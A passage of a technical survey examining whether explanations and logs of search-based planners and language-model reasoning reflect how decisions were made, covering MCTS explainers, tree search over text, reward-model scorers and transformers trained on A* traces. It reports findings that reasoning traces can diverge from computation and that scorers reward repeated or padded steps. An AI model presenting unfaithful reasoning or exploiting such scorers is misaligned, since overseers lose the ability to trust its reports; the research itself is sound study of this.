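One way to keep an explanation tied to the tree is to turn the user's question into a formula that a program can check. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) does this for a service that assigns passengers to vehicles. A dispatcher might ask whether the vehicle will pick up a passenger on time. The system writes this as AG(t_est ≤ t_p + t_a) in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about branching futures. AG means "in every state on every path", t_est is the estimated time, t_p is the requested pick-up time and t_a is the delay allowed.

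The program checks the formula at each node, records any violations and fills in a text template. In the paper's example about a drop-off, the planner had simulated about 150 scenarios, and the passenger arrived late in about 10% of them, by 23 minutes on average. These figures come from the tree. The template then gives the vehicle's other stops as the "primary reason" for the delay. The number of stops also comes from the tree, but the claim that they caused the delay is part of the template, and the formula doesn't test it.

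When asked why the planner did not choose another vehicle, the system first checks firm limits, such as the number of seats. A broken limit is a faithful reason, because the planner could not choose an option that broke one. If the vehicle breaks none, the system checks whether it would be late. Lateness did enter the reward that the planner maximised, a weighted sum of requests served and the timing of pick-ups and drop-offs, but the planner had no rule against missing a deadline. It may therefore have rejected a late vehicle mainly for another reason, and the vehicle it chose might also be late.

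In a survey of 82 people, participants rated these explanations above both a picture of the search tree and a map for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging reliability. These ratings measure how plausible people found the explanations, not whether the explanations were faithful.

The 2024 system accepted only questions that fitted its templates. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a language model that sorts free-form questions about a decision into 26 types and writes the logic. Ordinary code then computes the evidence from the tree, and a language model puts the result into words. The researchers wrote 620 questions with reference answers. On an automatic measure of factual consistency, the system scored 72% on a single try with OpenAI's GPT models, while GPT-4o on its own scored 42%. This measure covers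 only whether the facts are right, and an answer can report a tree correctly while misidentifying what decided the move.

### Letting a language model explain the tree directly

Experts have to rewrite the question types and formulas for each new problem. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Their system gives the user's question and the statistics from the relevant part of the saved tree to a language model, Llama 3.3, which writes the explanation. They tested it on FrozenLake, in which an agent must cross a small grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into holes, but often slides in a direction it didn't choose.

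The test set had only 21 questions, each paired with a saved tree. The model correctly identified the type of question in 18 cases and the position in 20, but the action the user was asking about in only 15. A separate step correctly decided in all 21 cases whether the tree held enough evidence for an answer. That step used fixed rules with a person involved, so its score doesn't measure the language model's accuracy.

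Lu and colleagues then checked whether each explanation mentioned the agent's chosen action, the action the user had asked about, and risk. Fifteen of the 21 passed every check. The paper's text and table differ on some details. The chosen action was mentioned in 15 explanations according to the text and 16 according to the table. The user's action was mentioned in 16 out of 18 according to the text and 19 out of 19 according to the table. With so few questions, these differences matter, although the broad result is the same.

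A more serious limitation is that the check only looks for mentions. An explanation passes the risk check if it mentions risk, even if the figure is wrong or risk didn't influence the planner. The paper describes it as an initial grounding check that cannot replace a full human evaluation. The check appears under the heading "Explanation Faithfulness", but it doesn't measure faithfulness in the sense used here.

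In the paper's sample answer, the user asks why the agent chose Left. The answer first says that Left had the highest average value of all possible actions, −0.733 over 363 visits. It then adds a paragraph on avoiding risk and ends with a list of data.

| Move | Average value | Risk in the list of data | Risk in the paragraph on avoiding risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.733 | 58.4% | Not given |
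| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Down | −0.789 | 78.4% | 34.1% |
| Up | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The first reason is only partly supported. The answer gives Left's total value as −265.91, and dividing that by 363 gives an average of −0.733, which is better than the averages for Right and Down. But a claim about all possible actions also needs a figure for Up. Lu and colleagues note this gap and point out that a user can't tell whether the missing action was unavailable, barely explored or just left out.

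The second reason is less sound, because the model gives the risk of moving Down as 34.1% in one place and 78.4% in another. If the lower figure is right, Down was much safer than Left, and a planner avoiding risk should have preferred it. If the higher figure is right, Left was safer, but its risk was only 1.6 percentage points below Right's. The answer contains all the keywords the check requires, and the check cannot detect the contradiction.

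### Did risk enter the decision at all?

Even with the 34.1% corrected, the paragraph would be faithful only if the planner used risk. Lu and colleagues don't state the planner's reward or its final selection rule. Their list of what the planner stores at each node includes visit counts, estimated values and the outcomes of moves, but no risk rate. Risk first appears among the figures passed to the model that writes the explanation, which suggests that it was calculated from the tree afterwards.

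In the standard version of FrozenLake, reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so an average could never be negative. A negative average means this planner must have used some kind of penalty, quite possibly for falling into a hole. If so, the average value already includes the danger, and the answer counts it twice by presenting risk as a further reason. But average value can't just be risk on another scale, because it falls by 0.028 both from Left to Right and from Right to Down, while the listed risk rises by 1.6 points the first time and 18.4 the second.

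The planner may also have had a separate rule about risk, which would make the second reason a real one, but nothing in the paper points to such a rule. The safest explanation is that Left had the best average value among the moves listed, assuming the planner chose by average. If the planner chose by visits, the explanation would need visit counts for the other moves too, and the answer includes only Left's.

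### Simulations run after the decision

"Why not" questions are hard to answer with MCTS because the search spends little time on options that look bad, so several of these systems run more simulations. Baier and Kaisers' "why not" command compares moves using only the finished tree, while their "think about" command searches the user's move further and then reports whether the program's recommendation has changed. An, Baier and colleagues extend the tree from a neglected option when a dispatcher asks for more information about it. Lu and colleagues also extend the tree, starting from the position in question, but they did not evaluate that step separately.

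The user can learn a lot about the option from the extra simulations, but the planner didn't have that evidence when it decided. In the invented example above, C had ten visits and an average of 0.40. Suppose a user asks why the program didn't choose C, and 500 new simulations average 0.30. The program rejected C based on the original ten trials, so it would be false to say that it rejected C for doing badly over 500. If the new simulations had averaged 0.58 instead, C would look better than A, and the same method couldn't explain why the program had rejected it.

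Baier and Kaisers allow for this second outcome. In their chess example, a deeper search might show that capturing the queen was good after all, and the program's evaluation would then match the student's. They warn against hindsight bias here, since the original search may still have used its time sensibly.

New simulations can also make the record inaccurate if the program adds them to the original tree. With 500 more visits, C would have 510 and A only 60, so the most-visits rule would pick C and the tree would no longer match the move the program made. Keeping an unchanged copy of the tree from the moment of decision avoids this. The explainer can then report both that the program passed over C after ten simulations with an average of 0.40, and that 500 more, run after the user asked, averaged 0.58.

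Users may well value the second part more. In the survey by An, Baier and colleagues, answers based on extra search were rated highest for showing how accurate the planner was, with 4.08 out of 5, against 3.98 and 3.96 for the two kinds based on the original tree. The differences are small, but the preference makes sense because fresh simulations are a good way to check whether a decision was right.

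## Language models inside an external search program

In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network rated the moves, but the rules of Go determined which moves were possible. When a program searches over text, a language model usually supplies the candidates and often the scores. Ordinary code calls the model, stores its replies, compares the scores and keeps or discards each candidate. The code can log each score when it is used, so the log is a recorded trace even though the model produced most of its contents.

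### Three ways to search over text

The simplest method is *best-of-n sampling*. The program asks the model the same question n times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. It then scores each complete answer and returns the highest-scoring one.

*Beam search over reasoning steps* also scores partial solutions. In each round, the program has the model generate P next steps for each of B partial solutions, scores the resulting B × P candidates, and keeps B of them.

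*Tree of Thoughts*, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats partial solutions as branches of a tree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) describe its cycle as branching at each step, evaluating the branches and pruning the weak ones. The evaluator is often a language model prompted to act as a judge. Some versions can also return to an earlier branch when the current one fails.

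A *process reward model* scores individual steps, and an *outcome reward model* scores finished answers. A tree search may use both, pruning with the first and choosing the final answer with the second. A high step score then helps keep a branch from being pruned but doesn't count in the final comparison.

### What the code fixes and what it leaves open

Suppose a shirt costs £40 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The program keeps only the best first step.

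| Proposed first step | Score | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| The sale price is 80% of the original, so 0.8p = 40 | 0.7 | Dropped |
| 20% of 40 is 8, so add 8 to 40 | 0.8 | Kept |
| 20% of 40 is 8, so subtract 8 from 40 | 0.2 | Dropped |

The model continues from the second step and answers £48. The correct answer is £50.

The log shows that the program continued from the second step because the rule keeps the highest-scoring step, and 0.8 was the highest score. Swapping the top two scores would make the program continue from the first step instead. The answer would then probably become £50, but the model would still have to write the rest of the solution and could make a mistake. In best-of-n, the answers are complete before the program compares them, so swapping the top two scores always changes which text the program returns.

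The log doesn't explain why the model proposed these three steps. The model drew the words at random from probabilities computed by a large neural network. The log also doesn't explain why the correct step scored only 0.7, because the scorer is usually another large network. Someone trying to repair this program would most need an explanation of that score.

Some scorers write a critique before giving a verdict, but the critique may not support the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examined models that had to choose the better of two responses. The models often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique, at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model built for judging. On maths problems, correct answers with invalid working were very rare. According to the paper, bad reasoning seldom produces the right answer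 to a maths problem because there are many possible answers, whereas a choice between two responses is easy to get right by luck.

### Faithfulness by construction

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) is an early attempt to make the trace trustworthy through the design of the program. Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its computations mirror the standard definition of a logically valid argument. This sense differs from the one used so far, but they aim for both. If the program can reach an answer only through the steps it displays, those steps should also explain the answer.

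Their system splits the work between separate language model calls, each of which receives only certain information. On school science questions, the calls work as follows.

| Model call | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The question, the supplied facts and earlier conclusions | Labels of the statements to combine |
| Inference | Only the selected statements | A new conclusion |
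| Halting check | The question and the newest conclusion | Yes or no: can the system answer yet? |
| Answer | The newest conclusion and the answer choices | One of the choices |
| Scoring | The question, the facts and the steps so far | The probability that the newest step is "correct" |

One question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model picks the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. The inference model combines them, and the result joins the facts available for the next round. A beam search uses the scores to select which chains of steps to continue.

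The selection model writes only labels, such as "sent 3", and code copies in the matching sentences, so the model cannot easily invent a fact. The system used made-up facts on at most 1% of the science problems, while a comparison model that wrote a proof and an answer in one pass used them on 60% of the harder set. The inference model never sees the question, so it cannot guess the answer and then write a conclusion to match.

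Creswell and Shanahan tested whether answers depended on the supplied facts by swapping those facts for ones from another problem. The swap reduced their system's accuracy from 72.4% to 9.4% when it ran without beam search. The comparison model's accuracy fell only from 64.6% to 30.0%, so it could often answer without the relevant facts. This is good evidence that their restrictions worked, although their system could reply "Unknown", which reduces lucky guesses.

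The evidence from a second dataset, of true-or-false logic puzzles, is weaker. There the answer step does receive the question, but Creswell and Shanahan point out that the dataset pairs every statement with its negation, so the question alone would give only 50% accuracy. When they removed the facts and left only the rules, the system declined to answer 69.7% of the puzzles and got 29.5% right. If both figures are shares of all the puzzles, it answered about 30% and got nearly all of those right, whereas guessing would have got about half of them right. Some information about the answers was evidently still getting through, and Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the rules themselves can leak it.

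The selection model also sees the question, so it could in effect choose an answer first and then pick statements that lead to it, like the selector in Jacovi and Goldberg's film-review example. The design doesn't rule this out, though the paper gives no evidence that it happened.

The restrictions also can't show what happens within a single call. Given the two statements about runways, the inference model might reach the correct conclusion by combining them or by producing a familiar sentence from its training data. Selecting statements that contradict common knowledge would help to separate the two, because a model that relied on its training would tend to return to the familiar version. The paper reports that the inference model usually draws correct conclusions from valid selections, which shows that the conclusions are consistent with the selected statements but not that they depend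 on them. The design therefore gives good grounds for trusting the links between calls, but much weaker grounds for trusting what happens within each call.

On the harder science set, the full system with beam search scored 72.9%, slightly below the 76.2% scored by a version that kept the search but let one model write whole proof steps. That version made up facts on 40% of the problems, so high accuracy doesn't indicate that a system's displayed reasoning is sound.

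### Logging named choices

Bamberger and colleagues' system, STATe, controls how each step begins, whereas Creswell and Shanahan controlled the input to each call. STATe's *controller* picks an action from a fixed list. For a persuasive argument, an action combines a structure, such as giving an example, with a subtopic, such as the success of existing bans on plastic. The program then writes the opening words, in this case "For example", and the language model has to continue from there. An evaluator scores the results, and beam search keeps the best.

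The log therefore lists a few named choices for each argument, which are much easier to read than sampled sentences. But the controller is also a language model, so the reason it picked an action is as hard to find as the reason for any other score.

To check whether the actions appeared in the text, Bamberger and colleagues generated 1,000 arguments for banning single-use plastics and had another model, GPT-5-mini, inspect them. The steps had the required structure 99.7% of the time, which is unsurprising because the program had already written their opening words. They covered the required subtopic 87.8% of the time. When the researchers replaced specific subtopics with general ones, such as "justice and fairness", coverage fell to 49.8%.

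A further model call then turns the steps into a finished argument, which can weaken the link to the log. The argument kept 96.2% of the required structures when the model copied the steps almost word for word, but only 63.4% when it could reorganise them freely. So even a log that tracks the reasoning steps well can be a poor guide to the final text.

The researchers also tested how well the log predicted quality. Language models compared pairs of arguments, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. For the plastics topic, the table gives each prediction's R², the share of the variation in quality that it accounted for in arguments held back for testing.

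| Information used for the prediction | Steps copied almost word for word | Steps freely reorganised |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the argument | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Length and which actions appeared | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Length, actions, and their order and combinations | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Length alone accounts for much of the first column, since model judges tend to favour long answers. The actions still add a good deal beyond length. The order of the actions adds a little when the steps are copied and nothing when the model may reorganise them. Some test arguments shared early steps with arguments used to fit the predictions, so the figures may be lower for entirely new search trees.

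Bamberger and colleagues claim only an association between actions and quality. The controller chooses each action based on the earlier ones, a problem they call sequential confounding. If it tends to choose "For example" after a strong opening claim, arguments with examples would score well even if the examples added nothing. Pruning may further distort the association, because the analysis covers only arguments that survived the search.

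In a test that came closer to an experiment, the researchers used the fitted model to pick 50 promising action sequences that the search had never tried, then forced the program to follow them. At matched lengths, the resulting arguments beat those from randomly chosen untried sequences in 78.7% of comparisons. This suggests that the choice of a whole sequence affects quality, at least as the judge measures it, but it doesn't show which action in the sequence helped. To test that, the researchers propose randomising the actions step by step.

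### Answers that no single branch explains

The methods described so far return the result of one branch, so their logs at least identify a winning path. Some programs combine branches instead. *ThoughtProbe* (Wang and Xu, 2025) grows a tree of partial solutions, finishes every surviving branch, and adds up the final scores of the branches that reach the same answer. It returns the answer with the highest total.

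Here is how that could work for the shirt problem, again with invented scores.

| Branch | Answer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £48 | 2.1 |
| 2 | £50 | 1.4 |
| 3 | £50 | 1.2 |

Branch 1 has the highest score, but £50 wins with a total of 2.6 to 2.1. If the program displayed branch 2 as its explanation, a reader would see a sound argument for £50 but not the reason the program chose it, because branch 2 alone would have lost to branch 1. Removing either branch 2 or branch 3 would change the answer to £48. If a fourth branch had also reached £50, with a score of 1.3, removing any one of the three would leave the answer at £50, so an accurate explanation would have to mention the total.

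The scores come from a simple classifier applied to the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone could break a score down exactly. But the individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so the breakdown would explain little. Wang and Xu trained the classifier to separate responses with correct step-by-step working from responses that gave only an answer. A high score therefore means that the hidden states resemble those of worked solutions, but the answer may still be wrong.

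Their results suggest that agreement between branches mattered more than the scores in the final choice. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the language model Mistral-7B reached 38.2% accuracy with summed scores, 39.2% with a simple count of branches and 27.8% with the single best branch. Summing and counting were within 2.5 percentage points of each other in all 12 combinations of model and dataset compared. The scores had already helped to decide which branches survived, but "most of the surviving branches agreed" would often be a fair summary of the final choice.

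In the same experiment, at least one of Mistral-7B's branches reached the right answer for 85.4% of the GSM8K problems, but the program returned that answer for only 38.2%. For nearly half the problems, then, the program generated the right answer but selected a different one. The log could show that the right answer had a lower total score, but not why its branches scored as they did.

A majority vote can also combine arguments that contradict one another. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues, 2026) considers questions that depend on unstated assumptions, such as whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention gifts. A language model supplies plausible assumptions, and a formal logic solver works out what follows from them. The program repeats this many times and returns the majority conclusion.

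A reader can check each proof because the solver follows fixed rules. But one proof may assume that guests should always bring gifts, and another that they should do so only when asked. Neither proof explains the program's answer, which depends on how many sampled proofs reached each conclusion. Those counts depend on which assumptions the language model tended to supply, and the solver has no information about that tendency.

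### What the scores respond to

A learned score often decides what a program keeps, so researchers have tried changing a scorer's input to see what affects the score. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from solved maths problems, leaving only the working and the answer. This usually changed the scores less than removing half of the working or altering the numbers in the question, even though a scorer that judged whether a solution answered the question should have had great difficulty without it.

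They then used the scores to choose between candidates. The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests. The stronger model had 7 billion parameters, was trained for maths and produced 16 candidates per question. The weaker one was a general model with 1 billion parameters and produced 8.

| What the scorer received | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by score | 64.4% | 24.8% |
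| The question and the solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| The solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| The solution with a different question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

For the stronger model, removing the question reduced the gain from selection by only 0.4 points, but the full gain was only 2.1 points. The weaker model's results are more informative. Selection kept about 70% of its gain when the scorer didn't see the question and lost all of it when the scorer received the wrong question, so that scorer did use the question when it had one.

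Xu and colleagues conclude that scorers mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the problem. The results fit that conclusion, but an explanation more favorable to the scorers could account for part of them. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal, so a scorer may be able to recover much of the missing question. Under either explanation, a logged score of 0.7 doesn't establish that the scorer checked the solution against the question.

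A scorer's training can also give its scores an unexpected meaning. Creswell and Shanahan labelled a step "correct" only if it was logically valid and lay on the shortest route to the answer. A low score could therefore mean that a step was valid but unnecessary.

Another problem is that wrong steps often score well. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that one widely used scorer, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of incorrect ones. They trace this partly to the training data. In one popular dataset, 73% of steps are correct but only 14% of complete solutions are, because a solution can contain many good steps before its first mistake. The bias didn't appear in another scorer, GenPRM-7B, which rejected 74% of incorrect steps but accepted only 52% of correct ones.

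The two kinds of error have different effects on best-of-n. Suppose a scorer accepts or rejects whole answers. Let p be the share of candidates that are right and α the share of wrong candidates that the scorer accepts. If it accepts every right candidate, the chance of returning a right answer approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α) as the number of samples grows. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.25, that is 0.5 / 0.625, or 80%, and further sampling can't raise it. If the scorer instead rejects some right answers but never accepts a wrong one, the chance approaches 100%. A wrong answer that the scorer accepts looks the same in the log as a right one, with a high score and the note "kept".

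Scores can also change when a solution's correctness has not. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered 4,687 maths solutions by repeating earlier steps, reordering steps where the logic allowed it, or inserting words such as "clearly". Repetition raised the score by more than 10% for nearly half the solutions rated by the scorer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Reordering did more damage to another scorer, Math-Shepherd, lowering the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.38 to about 0.23.

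When a scorer averages over steps, repeating steps can raise a solution's score without improving the solution. If four steps average 0.6, adding two repeated steps that each score 0.9 raises the average to (4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.7. The solution could then be chosen over a better one that scored 0.65. The log would correctly record the scores and the reason for the choice, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the chosen solution was better.

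Some scorers don't react to some of these changes. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two scorers hardly responded to rewording, although each missed some faults in logic. To learn what a score means, a developer therefore has to test the particular scorer, ideally on the kind of text it will rate.

### How often search changes the answer

A search might examine dozens of candidates and still return the answer that the model would have given without it. The scores would then be a poor explanation of the answer, much as AlphaGo Zero's search explains little about a move that its network would have played anyway.

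The difference in accuracy with and without search gives a minimum for how often search changes the answer. If accuracy rises by 10 points, search must have changed at least 10% of the answers.

| System and task | Without selection or search | With it | Minimum share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, stronger model, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 2.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, weaker model, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 10.4% |
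| Creswell and Shanahan, five-step logic puzzles | 38.4% | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Wang and Xu, Mistral-7B on GSM8K | 11.9% | 38.2% | 26.3% |

The true shares could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a search corrected 12 answers in 100 and turned 10 right answers wrong, accuracy would rise by only 2 points although 22 answers had changed. Replacing one wrong answer with another wouldn't affect accuracy. Still, the pattern is to be expected, because search has more room to change the answer when the model is weak or the problem is long.

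Selecting a different candidate can change the text a program returns without changing the answer. In best-of-16, if the candidates are independent and no scores tie, the first candidate has a one in 16 chance of scoring highest, so the program returns a different text about 94% of the time. But the stronger model in the experiments by Xu and colleagues solved 95.7% of the GSM8K problems without selection, so on most of them nearly all the candidates must have reached the same number. The program was mostly using the scores to choose between different ways of writing out the same solution.

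A program can check this for each question with almost no extra computation, by recording the model's first answer and comparing it with the answer the program returns. If both are £50, the log explains why the user received that particular explanation of the discount, but the reason the answer is £50 lies in the language model.

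## Transformers trained to write out A* search

In text-search systems, ordinary code usually runs the search and keeps the log. A language model can also learn to write out the entire search, with every candidate and score, before it answers. Researchers have trained models to do this with A*, a standard method of finding the shortest route between two points. The model generates this trace as text, but the format is so strict that a program can check it line by line, which is rarely possible for reasoning in ordinary prose.

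### How A* works and what it writes down

A* keeps an *open list* of maze cells it has found but not yet explored from, and a *closed list* of cells it has finished with. It gives each cell a score, f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the steps still to go. In the maze studies, h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls.

At each step, A* moves the cell with the lowest f from the open list to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it follows the route back to the start. With this h, the route it finds is always a shortest one.

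The program writes a trace, with a "create" line when it adds a cell to the open list and a "close" line when it closes a cell. Each line gives the cell's two coordinates, then its g and h values, each prefixed with "c". For example, a corridor might have four cells, from (0,0) to (3,0), with the start at (1,0) and the goal at (3,0).

| Line of the trace | f | What A* did |
|---|---|---|
| close 1 0 c0 c2 | 2 | Explored from the start |
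| create 0 0 c1 c3 | 4 | Found the cell on the left |
| create 2 0 c1 c1 | 2 | Found the cell on the right |
| close 2 0 c1 c1 | 2 | Chose the right-hand cell, because 2 is less than 4 |
| create 3 0 c2 c0 | 2 | Found the goal |
| close 3 0 c2 c0 | 2 | Closed the goal and stopped |

The plan is to go right twice. When A* writes these lines, they record the comparisons that produced the plan, but they may not when a language model writes them.

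### Replaying a model's trace

In the Searchformer project, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024, *Beyond A\**) trained transformers to write an A* trace followed by a route. For more than 90% of the test mazes, the models produced thousands of tokens (the units a language model reads and writes) without a mistake. This accuracy is not enough to conclude that such a model runs A* or that its trace shows how it found the route.

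Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion in *Beyond Semantics*, which was later revised and published in a journal as Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026). They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 30-by-30 mazes, each with its A* trace and shortest route. One model learned from mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two cells. Another learned from Searchformer-style mazes, in which random cells are walls and several routes may exist.

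Their checker replays a trace while keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if a line is malformed, if the model "creates" a wall or a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or if the model closes a cell that isn't on the open list or doesn't have the lowest f. The trace must also close the goal. A plan counts as correct if every step leads to a free neighbouring cell and the last reaches the goal.

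The table gives each model's results on new mazes of the kind it was trained on. The last three rows come from two further experiments, in which the researchers changed the training traces or continued the training.

| Training | Correct plans | Valid traces among the correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Searchformer-style mazes, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
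| Wilson mazes, traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |
| Searchformer-style mazes, traces from other mazes | 89.1% | 0% |
| Searchformer-style mazes, correct traces, then reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 43.4% |

The Wilson-trained model nearly always wrote a valid trace before a correct plan, but the Searchformer-style model solved about 11 of every 100 mazes after writing an invalid trace. For a separate model trained on 50,000 problems, the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 87.9% on held-out problems to 51.8% on the hardest problems.

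### Training on traces from other mazes

Stechly and colleagues shuffled the traces between problems to test whether their content mattered. Each training example contained a maze, the A* trace of an unrelated maze, and the correct route through the first maze. A model trained this way learns to write a well-formed search of some other maze, with a different start, goal and walls, so a reader couldn't work out the correct route from the trace.

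The models trained on shuffled traces scored 83.3% on Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct traces. On Searchformer-style mazes, they scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2%. When the researchers repeated the Searchformer-style training from a different random starting point, the scores were 86.8% and 64.9%. Shuffling the traces in a different way gave 86.4%.

The researchers also continued training the Searchformer-style model by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each maze 16 times, and training made attempts that ended in correct plans more likely. Plan accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The whole improvement came from correct plans with invalid traces, which rose from about 11 to 50 per 100 mazes, while correct plans with valid traces fell from about 46 to 39.

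Reinforcement learning didn't always have this effect. The Wilson-trained model's share of error-free responses, averaged over all the test mazes, rose from 42.6% to 47.8%. A smaller experiment measured how many of a model's correct plans on Wilson mazes came with valid traces. This share rose from 84.9% to 91.9% for a model that had learned from data with a quarter of the traces swapped, but fell from 30.3% to 13.2% for one that had learned from data with three-quarters swapped. Both models' plans improved, so training for correct plans can leave the traces either more or less valid.

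### The argument against reading the traces as reasoning

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) build a general argument on these results. They accept that models often answer better after writing intermediate text, but argue that the meaning a person finds in that text may have nothing to do with the improvement.

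Teaching a maze model to write irrelevant searches improved its routes, but should have ruined them if the model found routes by carrying out the searches it wrote. The Searchformer-style model wrote worse searches as it learned to find more routes, when its searches should have improved too. The conditions in these experiments also favored faithful traces, since the algorithm was known, the training traces contained no errors, and a program could check the results. A commercial model learns from text of all kinds and then from rewards for right answers, so there is even less reason to expect its written reasoning to match its computation.

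The traces also failed on problems that are trivial for A*. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) gave 100 grids in which the start and goal lay in open space to a model trained on Wilson mazes. A* would go almost straight to the goal on these grids, but the model solved five, and in many of the other cases it kept writing until it reached its length limit.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that intermediate text works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some extra text PA such that

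P(correct answer | T + PA) > P(correct answer | T),

and training teaches the model to write that text for itself. Nothing in the formula requires PA to make sense to a reader. They don't say that intermediate text can never have a readable meaning, only that it need not, and that any meaning may be left over from the training data. They also cite an experiment in which people who saw a model's reasoning became more likely to accept its wrong answers. Their advice is to check the answer itself. That is good advice for a maze, where a few lines of code can check a route, but it confirms only that the route works and leaves open why the model chose it.

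### Validity is not dependence

The swapped-trace experiment changed the training data and so produced a different model. It shows that a transformer can learn to solve mazes without a relevant written search. This is unsurprising, since *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that predicts shortest paths from distances between its internal representations. But the model trained on correct traces may have learned another method. As in the arithmetic experiment by Wang, Alazali and Zhong, whether a model uses its written steps may depend on how reliable those steps were in training. A swapped trace has no information about the route, so using it doesn't help a model predict the route, whereas using a correct trace does.

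If the model trained on correct traces does use them, that might explain why it did worse. A model that takes its route from a long trace will get the route wrong when the trace is wrong, while a model that ignores its trace avoids such mistakes. The Searchformer-style model's traces often went wrong, with at least one malformed line in 31% of its responses across all the test mazes. Stechly and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results as well as their own does.

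They call the connection between traces and plans loose. Their own figures suggest that it was fairly tight.

The Searchformer-style model's plan was correct after roughly 83% of the traces that broke no rule and roughly 11% of those that broke at least one, averaged over the five kinds of test maze. Part of that difference must come from maze difficulty, because an easy maze makes both the trace and the plan easier to get right. The figures therefore don't establish that the plan depends on the trace, but they do show that rule-abiding traces and correct plans tended to occur together.

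The checker is also very strict. If a model omits the "create" line for a dead-end cell far from the route and later closes that cell, the whole trace is invalid, even though the lines along the route still give the right plan. For traces of 1,000 lines, a validity rate of 81.1% corresponds to about one mistake in every 4,800 lines, if mistakes are equally likely everywhere. Length alone could produce the fall from 87.9% to 51.8%, since a trace five times as long with the same rate of mistakes would be valid about 0.879⁵ = 52% of the time. The published breakdown of errors pools all responses, so it can't be used to tell whether the invalid traces before correct plans had one small mistake or made no sense at all.

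A valid trace doesn't show that the model used it to produce the plan. A Wilson maze has only one direct route, so a valid trace and a correct plan will agree on that route even if the model worked them out separately. Disagreement between them is more informative. In 8.2% of the Wilson-trained model's responses, the trace broke no rule but the plan was not the one the trace implied. That is about one in six of its rule-abiding traces. The model may have ignored the trace or made a mistake in copying a long route from it.

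### Later experiments with other models and problems

The revised study also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger language model already trained on ordinary text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* steps written as English sentences. The table shows the share of correct plans on three kinds of maze. Depth-first mazes have long corridors, and drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
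|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces and routes | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces and routes | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Stechly and colleagues stress that the model trained on swapped traces did much better than the original model, which solved only 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But the model trained on routes alone did even better on all three kinds, so the swapped traces seem to have contributed nothing. Correct traces helped a lot on depth-first mazes and hurt somewhat on the caves. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen maze problems before, which would explain the high scores without traces.

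Two members of the group contributed to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a follow-up on school mathematics by Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026). The team used artificial word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained small models on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

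| Traces in the training data | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct, with the opening scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| From other problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Here irrelevant traces were no better than no traces, and the model needed relevant ones to solve long problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that long problems require more sequential steps than a model can complete internally, while an unfamiliar maze changes only the layout of the same grid. If so, the maze results may not carry over to tasks that a model can't solve without writing something down.

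For the scrambled traces, the researchers put the words and symbols of the first sentences in random order, and the model learned to write them that way. None of its traces passed the check, yet it performed as well as the model trained on correct ones, so an invalid trace can evidently still contain useful computation.

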